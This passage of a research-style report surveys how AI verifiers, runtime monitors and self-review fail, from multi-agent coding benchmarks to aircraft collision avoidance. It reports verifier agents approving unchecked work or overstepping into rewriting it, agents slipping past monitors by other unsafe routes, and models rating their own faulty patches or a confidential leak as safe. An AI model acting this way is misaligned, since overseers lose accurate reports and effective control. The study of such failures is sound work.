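The other 942 runs had no valid verdict because of software errors, timeouts or verifiers that never finished. Counting these as "fail" verdicts lowers the false-accept rate to 22.3% (384 of 1,720), because it credits the verifier with a correct rejection in each of those runs. If a missing verdict blocks the work, this rate is a reasonable estimate of how often the system approves a bad submission, but it is a poor measure of how well the verifiers judge.

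The grader could also be wrong. Kim and colleagues audited their 90-task leaderboard set and kept 57 tasks, requiring among other things that at least one known solution pass the grader. On those 57 tasks, the false-accept rate was 38.7%, down from 49.4%. Graders that no solution could satisfy may therefore explain some of the original rate, but most of it remained after the audit.

Kim and colleagues then read the 384 false accepts and found three recurring patterns. In the first, which was most common with Haiku 4.5, the verifier approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence. In the second, which was more common with Gemini-3 Flash, the verifier repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete without comparing it with the requirements. In the third, the verifier tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it. The researchers do not say how many cases fit each pattern.

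All three leave the same record, a "pass" from a party called the verifier, but they need different remedies. Requiring every verdict to cite evidence might catch a verifier that never looked, and removing write access stops a verifier from rewriting the work. But a verifier without write access can still approve work without looking at it, which is roughly what the enforced verifiers did.

### Removing the verifier

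A team could do better without a verifier. On 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. The partial score is the share of the grader's checks that a submission satisfied.

This finding shouldn't be generalized to all verifiers, because Gemini-3 Flash was the worst of the three by a wide margin. On the 90-task leaderboard, removing the verifier raised Gemini-3 Flash's pass rate from 25.6% to 27.8% (two tasks), but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, from 37.8% to 33.3% (four tasks). Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, reanalysed released runs from six models on 28 tasks and found that pass rates were 11 to 12 points lower for teams without a verifier. Heng calls this result descriptive because the versions also used different amounts of computation. A verifier seems to help some models and hurt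 others, and partial scores and pass rates can give different results.

The value of the whole team also depended on how well a single agent did alone. Kim and colleagues sorted the 155 tasks into five equal groups by the single agent's score. The team outscored the single agent by 15.7 points in the group where the single agent did worst and by 8.8 points in the next group, but scored 7 to 10 points lower in the other three. Across all the tasks, the team scored half a point higher, which is not a significant difference.

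Part of this pattern is probably an artefact, because the tasks are sorted by the single agent's score and the same score is then subtracted from the team's. If the single agent was unlucky on a task, the task falls in the bottom group and the team looks better by comparison. Good luck has the opposite effect near the top. Some slope would therefore appear even if teams made no difference.

The verifier in this experiment had no permission to edit the code, so Kim and colleagues can't be literally right when they attribute the losses on easier tasks to verifier edits. One of their examples suggests that the verifier's requests caused the losses instead. For a bug report from Django, a widely used web framework, the executor had written a patch that would have improved the score. The verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor overdid it and broke one of the original tests.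 The team scored 0.25, against 0.33 without the verifier.

A verifier limited to verdicts can still do harm, because an executor may follow bad advice. But Kim and colleagues could trace the failure because both the advice and the executor's response stayed on record. In another example, a build involving several programming languages, the verifier rejected two attempts that would have broken the build, and the team got full marks while the single agent scored 0.45.

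### People as verifiers

Kim and colleagues also ran a small study in which 18 people completed 40 sessions. In 12 sessions one person did the whole task. In 17 "hybrid" sessions a person worked with an AI planner and an AI executor and gave the final verdict. In the other 11, three people filled the three roles under the same restrictions as the agents.

| Sessions | Median time | Median recorded actions | "Pass" verdicts | Passed every check |
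|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 11 minutes | 6 | Not recorded | 1 of 12 |
| One person with two agents | 3 minutes | 2 | 16 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Three people | 26 minutes | 39 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

People paired with agents tended to approve the agents' work quickly and submit it. The work they approved was usually close to complete, passing 79% of the checks on average, but it was seldom fully correct. The last column understates success because the regrading could not fully reproduce one of the required tests.

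The three-person teams' results are a reason not to blame the models alone. These teams took far longer and communicated far more, yet their human verifiers still approved every submission. In surveys, team members rated the verifier's role slightly more valuable than the other two, and only 4 of 32 responses named missed verification as a main cause of trouble. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the agents' poor record. But people who miss a fault generally don't know they missed it, so the survey is weak evidence that human verifiers missed little, and the regraded results suggest otherwise.

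The study has too few sessions to rank people against models. Participants also chose their own tasks, and the tasks in team sessions were mostly hard, so differences between the three kinds of session may be partly due to the tasks.

### What newer models change

TeamBench capped the number of turns and passed work between roles mainly through files. It did not test longer discussions or roles that change during a job. The cap may affect verdicts a good deal, because a rejection is useful only if the executor has turns left to respond, and sending work back helps little when the verifier is nearly out of turns. Developers who allow more turns might see more rejections and fewer attempts by the verifier to edit the work.

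The verdict experiment used three compact models that newer ones have since overtaken. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six more recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed short Python and Java programs and wrongly approved only about 1% of the faulty ones. That rate is far below 49.4%, but the tasks also differed. A planted bug in a short function is much easier to see than a missing requirement in a whole project, and Farrag's reviewers had no executor telling them that the work was finished.

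Heng also ran new teams on three hard TeamBench tasks, using gpt-6-sol. On one task, turning a specification into tests, ordinary teams produced a bad certification in all five runs. Stricter controls, including a rule that certification required a successful rerun of the visible check, reduced this to two of five. So a newer model did not fix unreliable sign-off on at least one difficult task. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of prompt-only and enforced verifiers, so the 256 and 72 edit attempts remain a single result from one set of models.

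### The case for letting the verifier fix things

A verifier that has found a fault has often done most of the work of fixing it. Sending the code back takes another round, and the executor may misunderstand the complaint. TeamBench gives some support for letting the verifier make the fix, since prompt-only teams, whose verifiers could edit freely, passed about as often as teams with enforced roles.

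Farrag offers better support. When reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program and proposed a fix, the fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of reviews, and in 85.1% for the programs with the most thorough tests. For a small team with good tests and changes that are easy to undo, accepting those fixes directly might well be sensible.

The other 90 submissions are correct, and a verifier that edits them can break them. Asking reviewers for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised the share of correct programs they rejected from 3.7% to 5.9%, or about five of the 90. If the verifier only gives verdicts, a false alarm wastes some time, and the executor can object. A verifier with write access can act on its false alarm and change correct code, and some of the edits that Farrag's reviewers proposed for correct programs did introduce failures. In the shop example, the complaint about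 the $50 order is valid, but the edit breaks the handling of discounts.

A checking agent also seems able to provide much of the benefit without write access. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models. In four of them, a separate critic inspected the work and ran its own tests but could not change anything, and the original agent made the repairs. In one task, the agent had declared a search pattern for log files finished. The critic tested the pattern on a line with the date before the internet address, the pattern missed it, and the agent made the correction.

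On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the four critic designs solved 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points more tasks than no added check and cost 13% to 25% more. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, they gained 3.9 to 6.6 points at almost no extra cost. These results show that a verifier can be useful when it can run things but not change anything, a combination TeamBench did not test. They don't show that verifiers that make repairs do worse, because Zhang and colleagues did not test a critic with permission to edit.

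Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, went further and hid the source code from the checker. One model wrote engineering simulations while another tested a compiled version that it could run but not read, and only the tester could approve a submission. With GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, the estimated chance of getting a task right three times in a row was 88.8%. When each model wrote its answer in one go, without running anything, the chance was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. Some of the gain surely comes from being able to run code, and Hamdi and colleagues did not test either model alone with that ability. Counting also the runs with the roles swapped, the testers approved 16 wrong submissions out of 170.

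The same experiments show why a repair needs its own check. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 failed submissions from agents that had tested their own work. In 15 of them, the agent had changed the code after its last test. One of these changes produced a negative value for a quantity that can only grow. These were single agents, not verifiers, but a verifier that edits the work and then approves it also releases a version that nobody has tested.

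An edit to the line in question may not fix the problem, so the edit itself has to be checked. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) describes a simple rule, applied to artificial revision histories, that treated a reviewer's complaint as settled once the relevant line had changed. The rule wrongly marked 460 of 631 unresolved problems as fixed. The histories were built to include misleading edits, so the proportion means little for real projects, but the weakness is real. The shop's verifier did change the line it had complained about, so this rule would have treated its complaint as settled.

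A separate check on a repair can be quick, because the new reader mainly needs to look at what the verifier changed. The executor is often the natural choice because it has the context behind the original code. In the shop example, it would see that the verifier had changed one condition and removed the discount from it. If the executor accepts a repair, an agent other than its author has read every line, but both agents could still miss an error that arises only from the combination of their code. Rerunning the tests on the final version helps catch some of these errors, provided neither agent has rewritten the tests to fit the code.

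## When a monitor takes over control

A monitor may have only seconds to act, so it cannot always send a mistake back for correction, as a verifier of unreleased code can. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called out the altitude and then the command to pull up, and the instructor radioed from another aircraft for the student to recover, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

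This was a role takeover, because a system that normally monitored the flying took control, as its designers intended. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, in which a trusted mechanism checks an untrusted controller while it operates and overrides it when necessary. The untrusted controller can be a person, as it was here, or software too complex to verify.

### The Simplex architecture

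The best-known version is the 1990s Simplex architecture, which Sha (2001) described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller normally runs the system. A decision module monitors it and hands control to a simple, verified controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program works but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item, and they set a timer. A small checker then reads through the output to see whether it is in order. If the output is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

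Aircraft are harder to monitor because a computer often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. It can still work out whether the simple controller could recover the aircraft afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest without confirming that they are correct. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its sophisticated normal flight software should stay within the range of conditions that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

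*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints at that moment. The recoverable set, R, contains the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system inside R forever. A car moving at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

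Let x be the current state, u the complex controller's proposed command, and b(x) the simple controller's command. Let F(x, u) be the predicted state one step later if the system carries out u. The switching rule is:

- if F(x, u) is in R, send u
- otherwise, send b(x)

A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it. Either the decision module has checked that the next state is in R, or the simple controller is acting from a state in R, which, by the definition of R, keeps the system there. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands.

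For a car approaching a wall, the simple controller can just brake as hard as possible. If the car is d metres away, travels at v metres per second and can slow by a metres per second every second, its stopping distance is v²/2a. The state is recoverable when

d ≥ v²/2a

Suppose the car is 28 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, its brakes decelerate it at a = 8 metres per second squared, and the decision module runs every tenth of a second. The complex controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. After one step the car would be 25.99 metres from the wall at 20.2 metres per second and would need 25.50 metres to stop, so the module allows the command. After a second step it would be 23.96 metres away and would need 26.01 metres to stop, so the module rejects the second command and brakes, and the car stops about half a metre from the wall.

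That result depends on an accurate model of the car. If the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, the car travels another two metres before it starts braking and hits the wall. Designers therefore shrink the region where the complex controller may operate, so that the switch happens earlier. The simple controller and decision module must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee, so the complex software must not be able to crash them.

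Designers also have to decide when the takeover ends. Returning control as soon as the state looks safe can make the system switch back and forth between controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead has the decision module wait until the simple controller has stabilised the system. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and some other systems wait for a human operator to assess the problem and hand control back.

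### Doers and checkers in cars

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, proposed a similar split for self-driving cars that separates the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions. Engineers call this a doer/checker pair. The doer might plan a route through traffic, while the checker only has to check that the planned path avoids obstacles.

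A simple checker tends to be cautious. It may leave a wide margin around every obstacle to simplify the calculation, and so keep the car out of an alley only slightly wider than the car. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, warn against fixing this by letting the doer signal to the checker that the alley is safe, because a malfunctioning doer could then override the checker just when the check is needed. The doer would have to be engineered as rigorously as the checker, which defeats the purpose of separating them.

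They suggest testing a design by assuming that the doer knows all of it and tries to cause the worst possible accident. If the doer could succeed, safety depends on the doer as well as the checker. Assuming malice also exposes ordinary faults. For example, some designs rely on a "heartbeat", a regular signal from the doer that it is still working, but a timer can keep sending the signal after most of the driving software has crashed.

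Auto GCAS seems to break the rule against overrides, since a pilot can interrupt its manoeuvre or turn it off. The pilot is therefore part of what keeps the aircraft safe, by Koopman, Kane and Black's test. It is reasonable to let a trained pilot who has information the system lacks override it, but it would be a poor choice to let unverified software override a checker meant to catch that software's errors.

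### Why the checker stays simple

Verifying software takes a lot of work. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues cite an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines that took 25 to 30 person-years and some 200,000 lines of proof to verify. A checker as complicated as the doer would be about as hard to verify, and the system would have two controllers that nobody could fully trust. If they disagreed, the design would provide no way to tell which was right. A second implementation may catch some errors, but Chow and colleagues say it adds less confidence than people often assume. It adds even less if both controllers rely on the same faulty interpretation of the camera images.

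But a monitor can also be too simple. Chow and colleagues want a car's monitor to be verifiable, honest (it intervenes only when it needs to) and sound (it prevents accidents across a wide range of normal conditions). A monitor can be sound without being honest if it never lets the car move, or honest without being sound if it never intervenes. They argue that a conventional monitor can't have all three properties, because being both honest and sound requires sophisticated perception, which makes the monitor too complex to verify.

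Snow can confuse a simple monitor that relies on lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, including snowflakes. If the monitor ignores small clusters of nearby reflections, it may miss a motorcycle, and if it reacts to them, it may brake for snow on an empty road.

Chow and colleagues give the main controller more work, but the monitor doesn't rely on its conclusions. The controller picks out laser readings that passed between the snowflakes, and the monitor checks that these cover the lane densely enough to rule out an obstacle. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can't forge them. The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The method still depends on working sensors, but the monitor no longer has to filter out snow. The TeamBench verifiers that repeated an executor's claim of completion had no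 comparable evidence requirement.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), standardises this approach for aviation. It calls the untrusted part the complex function. A safety monitor watches the behaviour of that function or of the aircraft, and when either crosses a set threshold, a switch hands control to a recovery function. The monitor may return control once the complex function's behaviour is acceptable again. A person can serve as either the complex function or a recovery function.

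The standard offers an alternative to proving in advance that every component will work, which may be impossible for a machine-learning autopilot. It still requires careful engineering. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the assurance level that the complex function's job demands, even if that is the highest safety-critical level.

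The complex function may operate only in conditions where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developers must build it or forbid operation in those conditions. For example, an autopilot that can fly in heavy icing shouldn't do so if the recovery function can't keep the aircraft safe there.

One attraction is that developers should be able to update the complex function without repeating the whole safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that this benefit is not automatic, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the separation it depends on. Developers therefore need to check that their safety argument makes no assumptions about the component they plan to replace.

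### Warning, stopping and substituting

A monitor may have the power to warn, stop an action, or substitute its own. Each power is useful in different circumstances and needs a different check on the monitor.

A warning leaves the decision to whoever receives it, so that person checks the monitor's judgment each time. The F-16's warnings were correct, but the only person who could act on them was unconscious. A reviewer can later search the log of warnings for false alarms. Finding missed dangers is harder because the reviewer must look at cases in which the monitor gave no warning.

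Giving a monitor the power to stop actions works when doing nothing is safe. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. If the pump refuses a dose, the patient may be in pain, but a nurse can review the refusal and correct the problem. Blocking the controls of a diving aircraft, however, would not make it safe. Wrongful refusals also tend to be noticed, because a doer that has been stopped has a reason to object. A third party should settle the objection, because the doer should not be able to overrule the monitor and the monitor should not judge its own refusal. Wrongly allowed actions attract no such objections, so someone has to check a sample of allowed actions to find them.

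When a monitor substitutes its own action, it takes over the work it was checking, and there may be nobody left to check the monitor. Most of the checking therefore has to happen before and after the takeover. The F-16 version of Auto GCAS has one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots could learn to expect. The system also records data about each activation so that investigators can later establish whether it was justified, ideally without relying only on the people who built the system.

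The designers of Auto GCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Avoiding interference mattered because pilots could turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead them to do so. To find the right moment to intervene, engineers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they counted an intervention as free of nuisance if it came no more than 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground.

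### Emergency access and small teams

Organisations also need to let people take over. Nash and Poland's solution to the lunch-break problem requires another authorised colleague, who may not be available at three in the morning. Break-glass access gives one person extra permissions in an emergency. A hospital might use it to let a doctor open the records of an unconscious patient who is not on the doctor's list.

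Suppose an online shop's payments fail overnight and only one engineer is on call. She opens an emergency account and enters her reason. The system alerts the security team, and it ends her access after an hour unless she gives a new reason. It also sends a log of her actions to a place where she can't edit it. The next day, a colleague who took no part in the repair compares the log with her reason and reviews any changes she made. Someone then replaces the emergency password.

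Auto GCAS can perform one tested manoeuvre, but the engineer can do almost anything the account allows. The time limit and the review only partly make up for the lack of advance verification. A reviewer can discover that she copied customer records, but can't undo the copying. Break-glass access keeps a record so that someone independent can judge her actions afterwards, but nobody gets the chance to veto them beforehand. If she uses it every week, emergency access has become part of her normal job, and the organisation should change her permissions or hire someone.

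A team that will always be small needs compensating controls, which are safeguards that partly make up for its inability to separate duties. A charity with one bookkeeper could have the bank send statements directly to a trustee, who compares them with the invoices. It could also require the trustee's approval for large payments. Someone else could keep the books for two weeks a year, since a stand-in may notice the kind of problem the auditors in Dixon missed.

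Two programmers who sometimes have to release their own urgent changes could review each other's changes the next morning and run tests that neither can alter alone. These measures work best where mistakes are easy to reverse. A next-day review is little use for an action such as deleting the only copy of a database, so waiting for the other programmer is usually better.

### When a takeover keeps oversight intact

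These cases suggest five conditions for a takeover that preserves oversight:

- People set the trigger in advance, and the doer can't disable it or forge the evidence behind it.
- The monitor acts while its fallback can still work.
- The fallback is narrow, and someone has tested it before the emergency.
- Control returns to the doer, or passes to a person, under a rule fixed in advance.
- The monitor can't edit the record of what it did, and another party reviews both its action and any work it leaves behind.

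Auto GCAS comes close to meeting all of them. Break-glass access has a much broader fallback, so it depends more on the last two. Calling the verifier in the free-shipping example or the lead agent that took over the server code a monitor would not make its takeover a safety measure. The verifier had no emergency, since the code was not yet live, and no other party reviewed its repair. The lead agent was responding to a slow worker, and nothing limited what it could edit.

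### Language-model agents

The approach carries over best to physical systems, where quantities such as stopping distance do not depend on how complicated the learned component is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as the runtime safeguard for vehicles and other machines with learned components.

An agent that works with files, databases and email has no equally obvious recoverable set. Its state includes the messages it has sent and whatever people have done in response. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that systems built on foundation models typically lack both certified operating regions and verified fallbacks with formal switching conditions. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt these ideas to agents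 that fail because they reason badly or ignore protocols.

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database and starts overwriting recent addresses. If the monitor stops the agent, half the records will be left in each database. If the monitor restores yesterday's backup, the shop will lose today's orders. If the monitor does nothing, the agent will overwrite more addresses. The monitor can't work out which option is right from a general definition of a "safe action".

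The developers could have created a safe action by closing the shop for an hour and taking a snapshot of the database. The recoverable set would then contain every state that restoring the snapshot could fix. The monitor could let the agent rearrange records freely but hold any emails to customers for approval, because restoring the snapshot cannot unsend them. Even so, the agent could finish the move with subtly wrong records that nobody notices until the shop reopens.

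Even where a safe region exists, someone has to express it in a form that software can check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour. On one benchmark, language models preserved the right meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language. A monitor that perfectly enforces a mistranslated rule can still allow the harm the rule was supposed to prevent.

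The same survey found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way of enforcing safety, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. In one study of agents that carried out transactions, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". They give seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

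Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe action will get past an imperfect monitor. If an agent makes ten unsafe attempts and the monitor has an independent 94% chance of catching each one, at least one gets through about 46% of the time. The Simplex rule avoids this problem by testing whether an action would take the system out of the recoverable set, so the same test applies to every way of leaving it. Most agent monitors have no such set, so they have to recognise each bad action individually.

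*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of checks could be enough, because three things can first be checked at different stages: whether a plan matches the user's intent, whether the environment is as expected, and whether a machine can physically carry out the plan. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the database example, where a snapshot protects the records without showing that the user wanted them moved.

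Some recent designs keep the separation but offer weaker guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts a gate in front of changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is sensible remains probabilistic. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a test for industrial advice, a language model proposes an action and an independent evaluator decides whether it is eligible. Its designers say it does not inherit the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

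These limits matter most when the monitor is a language model. Some systems let one agent approve or deny another's actions. If the reviewing agent can also write replacement commands, it becomes a second complex controller with no verified fallback behind it. A safer design would let it choose only from a few interventions that people have tested, such as pausing the agent, revoking its credentials or restoring a snapshot. A person or a separate verifier would then examine what happened and decide whether the work should resume.

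## How models judge work they have just produced

The self-review threat that accountants guard against also arises when language models judge their own work. Researchers have measured three different effects, which people often treat as one.

Suppose a model writes a function that averages a product's customer ratings. The function crashes for a product with no ratings, because it divides by zero.

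- Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above comparable outputs from others. The model would choose its own function over another model's version that is just as good or better.
- Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same item more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The model might give the function 8 out of 10 when it appears as the model's own earlier message, but 4 when a user pastes it into a new conversation.
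- The self-correction blind spot is a failure to fix an error in the model's own output that the model does fix in other people's text. The model would point out the division by zero in the pasted function but carry on past it in its own.

An agent that reviews its own code change usually sees only one version, so self-attribution bias is the most direct threat to its judgement. Self-preference has been studied for longer, though, and disputes over how to measure it shaped later experiments.

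### Choosing its own output

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare pairs of news summaries without telling them who had written each one. All three favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 could also identify its own with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, and the models favoured it more as they got better at recognising it.

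In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as theirs. On the other, the swap made no clear difference. The order of the summaries also affected every model's choices. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the two summaries changed places, and even GPT-4 did so 25% of the time, so the researchers averaged the results over both orders.

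Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require a model to recognise anything. They used conversations in which people had voted for the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

The researchers then looked at perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model. Most of the models they could measure judged low-perplexity answers more favorably than people did, and whether a model had written the answer itself made little difference. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a preference for familiar text would look like a preference for its own. They couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

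A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics problems, factual questions and coding tasks, which have checkable answers. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the two strongest judges chose their own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 95% to 97% of the time, so most of their self-preference was justified.

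Judges did much worse on problems they had answered incorrectly themselves. When Qwen2.5-72B, the best-performing judge, got a mathematics problem wrong, it chose its own answer over a correct one 86% of the time. Weaker judges made more errors but chose their own wrong answers less often. This is bad for a system that relies on self-review, because a strong model's rare errors are the ones the review is meant to catch.

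Chen and colleagues' figure may not be due to authorship alone, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem is probably also bad at judging solutions to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. In their rerun of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning on average, and other models' wrong answers about 34%. Only the 20-point difference could come from authorship, and that estimate is based on 20 problems.

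Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured remained after this correction. Most of it had come from judges that couldn't tell which answer was right, rather than from judges favouring their own work. Such judges still approve bad work, so their verdicts remain unreliable, but hiding the author's identity won't fix the problem.

### Families of models and newer tests

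A reviewer from the same company may share some of the bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people rate more than 5,000 answers from nine models, and then had the same nine models rate them too. Leaving out some constants, they fitted this equation to the scores:

judge's score = β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if another model in the judge's family wrote it)

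Here γ is the extra score a judge gives its own answers at equal quality, and λ is the extra score it gives answers from related models. Both were positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while γ was negative for Llama 3 8B. Human scores are an imperfect measure of quality, especially for qualities on which the human raters often disagreed, but they keep the method from treating a judge's high score for a good answer as bias.

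The newest studies disagree about whether self-preference persists under careful controls. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences. The models then rated the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Two judges barely distinguished between selections, giving one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time. The preference disappeared once the researchers excluded those two and accounted for how good each selection was and how strict each judge was.

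*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even when judges graded against a checklist. On coding tasks, the bias persisted among the texts that were least surprising to the judge, so familiarity doesn't fully explain it. The bias was also stronger when the judge recognised its own output.

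These results may be compatible. Chae and colleagues' selections contained no sentences written by the models, so a judge had little by which to recognise its own work, while medical answers and code show many of a model's habits of phrasing and layout. If so, self-preference is real but smaller than the early figures suggested, and it depends on the work showing its author's style.

### The same patch, rated in different places

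All these comparisons involve different pieces of work by different authors, so it is hard to separate quality from bias. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Self-Attribution Bias* by keeping the work the same and changing only where it appeared in the conversation.

A conversation with a model consists of turns that alternate between the user and the model. Khullar and colleagues compared three arrangements:

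- In the same-turn condition, the model produces the work and rates it within one response.
- In the previous-turn condition, the work appears as the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the fresh-context condition, the work appears in the user's message at the start of a new conversation.

The researchers also varied who had really done the work. In on-policy evaluation, a model judges work it has just produced. In off-policy evaluation, it judges fixed work from elsewhere, even if the conversation makes the work look like its own. Researchers can create that appearance by prefilling, which means inserting text into the conversation as though the model had written it.

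The experiments covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In the code-correctness task, a model wrote a patch for a real software bug and rated it, and the project's own tests determined whether the patch worked. Khullar and colleagues picked bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that many patches would be plausible but wrong.

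In the code-risk task, the researchers planted code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and encouraged unsafe practices, such as building database commands in a way that attackers can exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, so every patch was unsafe and the task tested the model's judgement rather than its coding. The model then rated each patch's security risk and, separately, recommended whether to approve it.

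The computer-use tasks involved actions instead of code. One set had 200 fixed scenarios with scam emails, fake virus warnings and genuine system messages. In another, an agent under threat of replacement handled a company's email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### What the ratings lost

The main measure for the correctness task was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always rates working patches higher scores 1.

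The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated its own patch in a later turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. This means that the share of pairs in which it rated a faulty patch above a working one rose from about 1 in 100 to 8 in 100 and 11 in 100, respectively. Most of the change came from faulty patches, whose ratings went up, while the ratings of working patches changed much less.

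The effect on approvals was larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the planted advice when the patch appeared as its own work. A fivefold rise can start from a low base, so the ratio doesn't show how many unsafe patches would get through. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 after apparently taking the action itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

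The bias appeared mostly when the model had actually produced the work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. This comparison changes both the judge and the author, so it isn't conclusive by itself. But Khullar and colleagues also had models rate one another's patches in many combinations, and the inflation was concentrated where models rated their own patches, whereas a generally friendlier prompt would have raised the ratings for everyone's.

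This was not true of every task. The 200 scenarios were all off-policy, and ratings still shifted. On ethics essays, which were also off-policy, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when an essay was presented as their own. Self-attribution bias is therefore best documented for code that a model has just written, and is less predictable elsewhere.

### Why saying "you wrote this" is different

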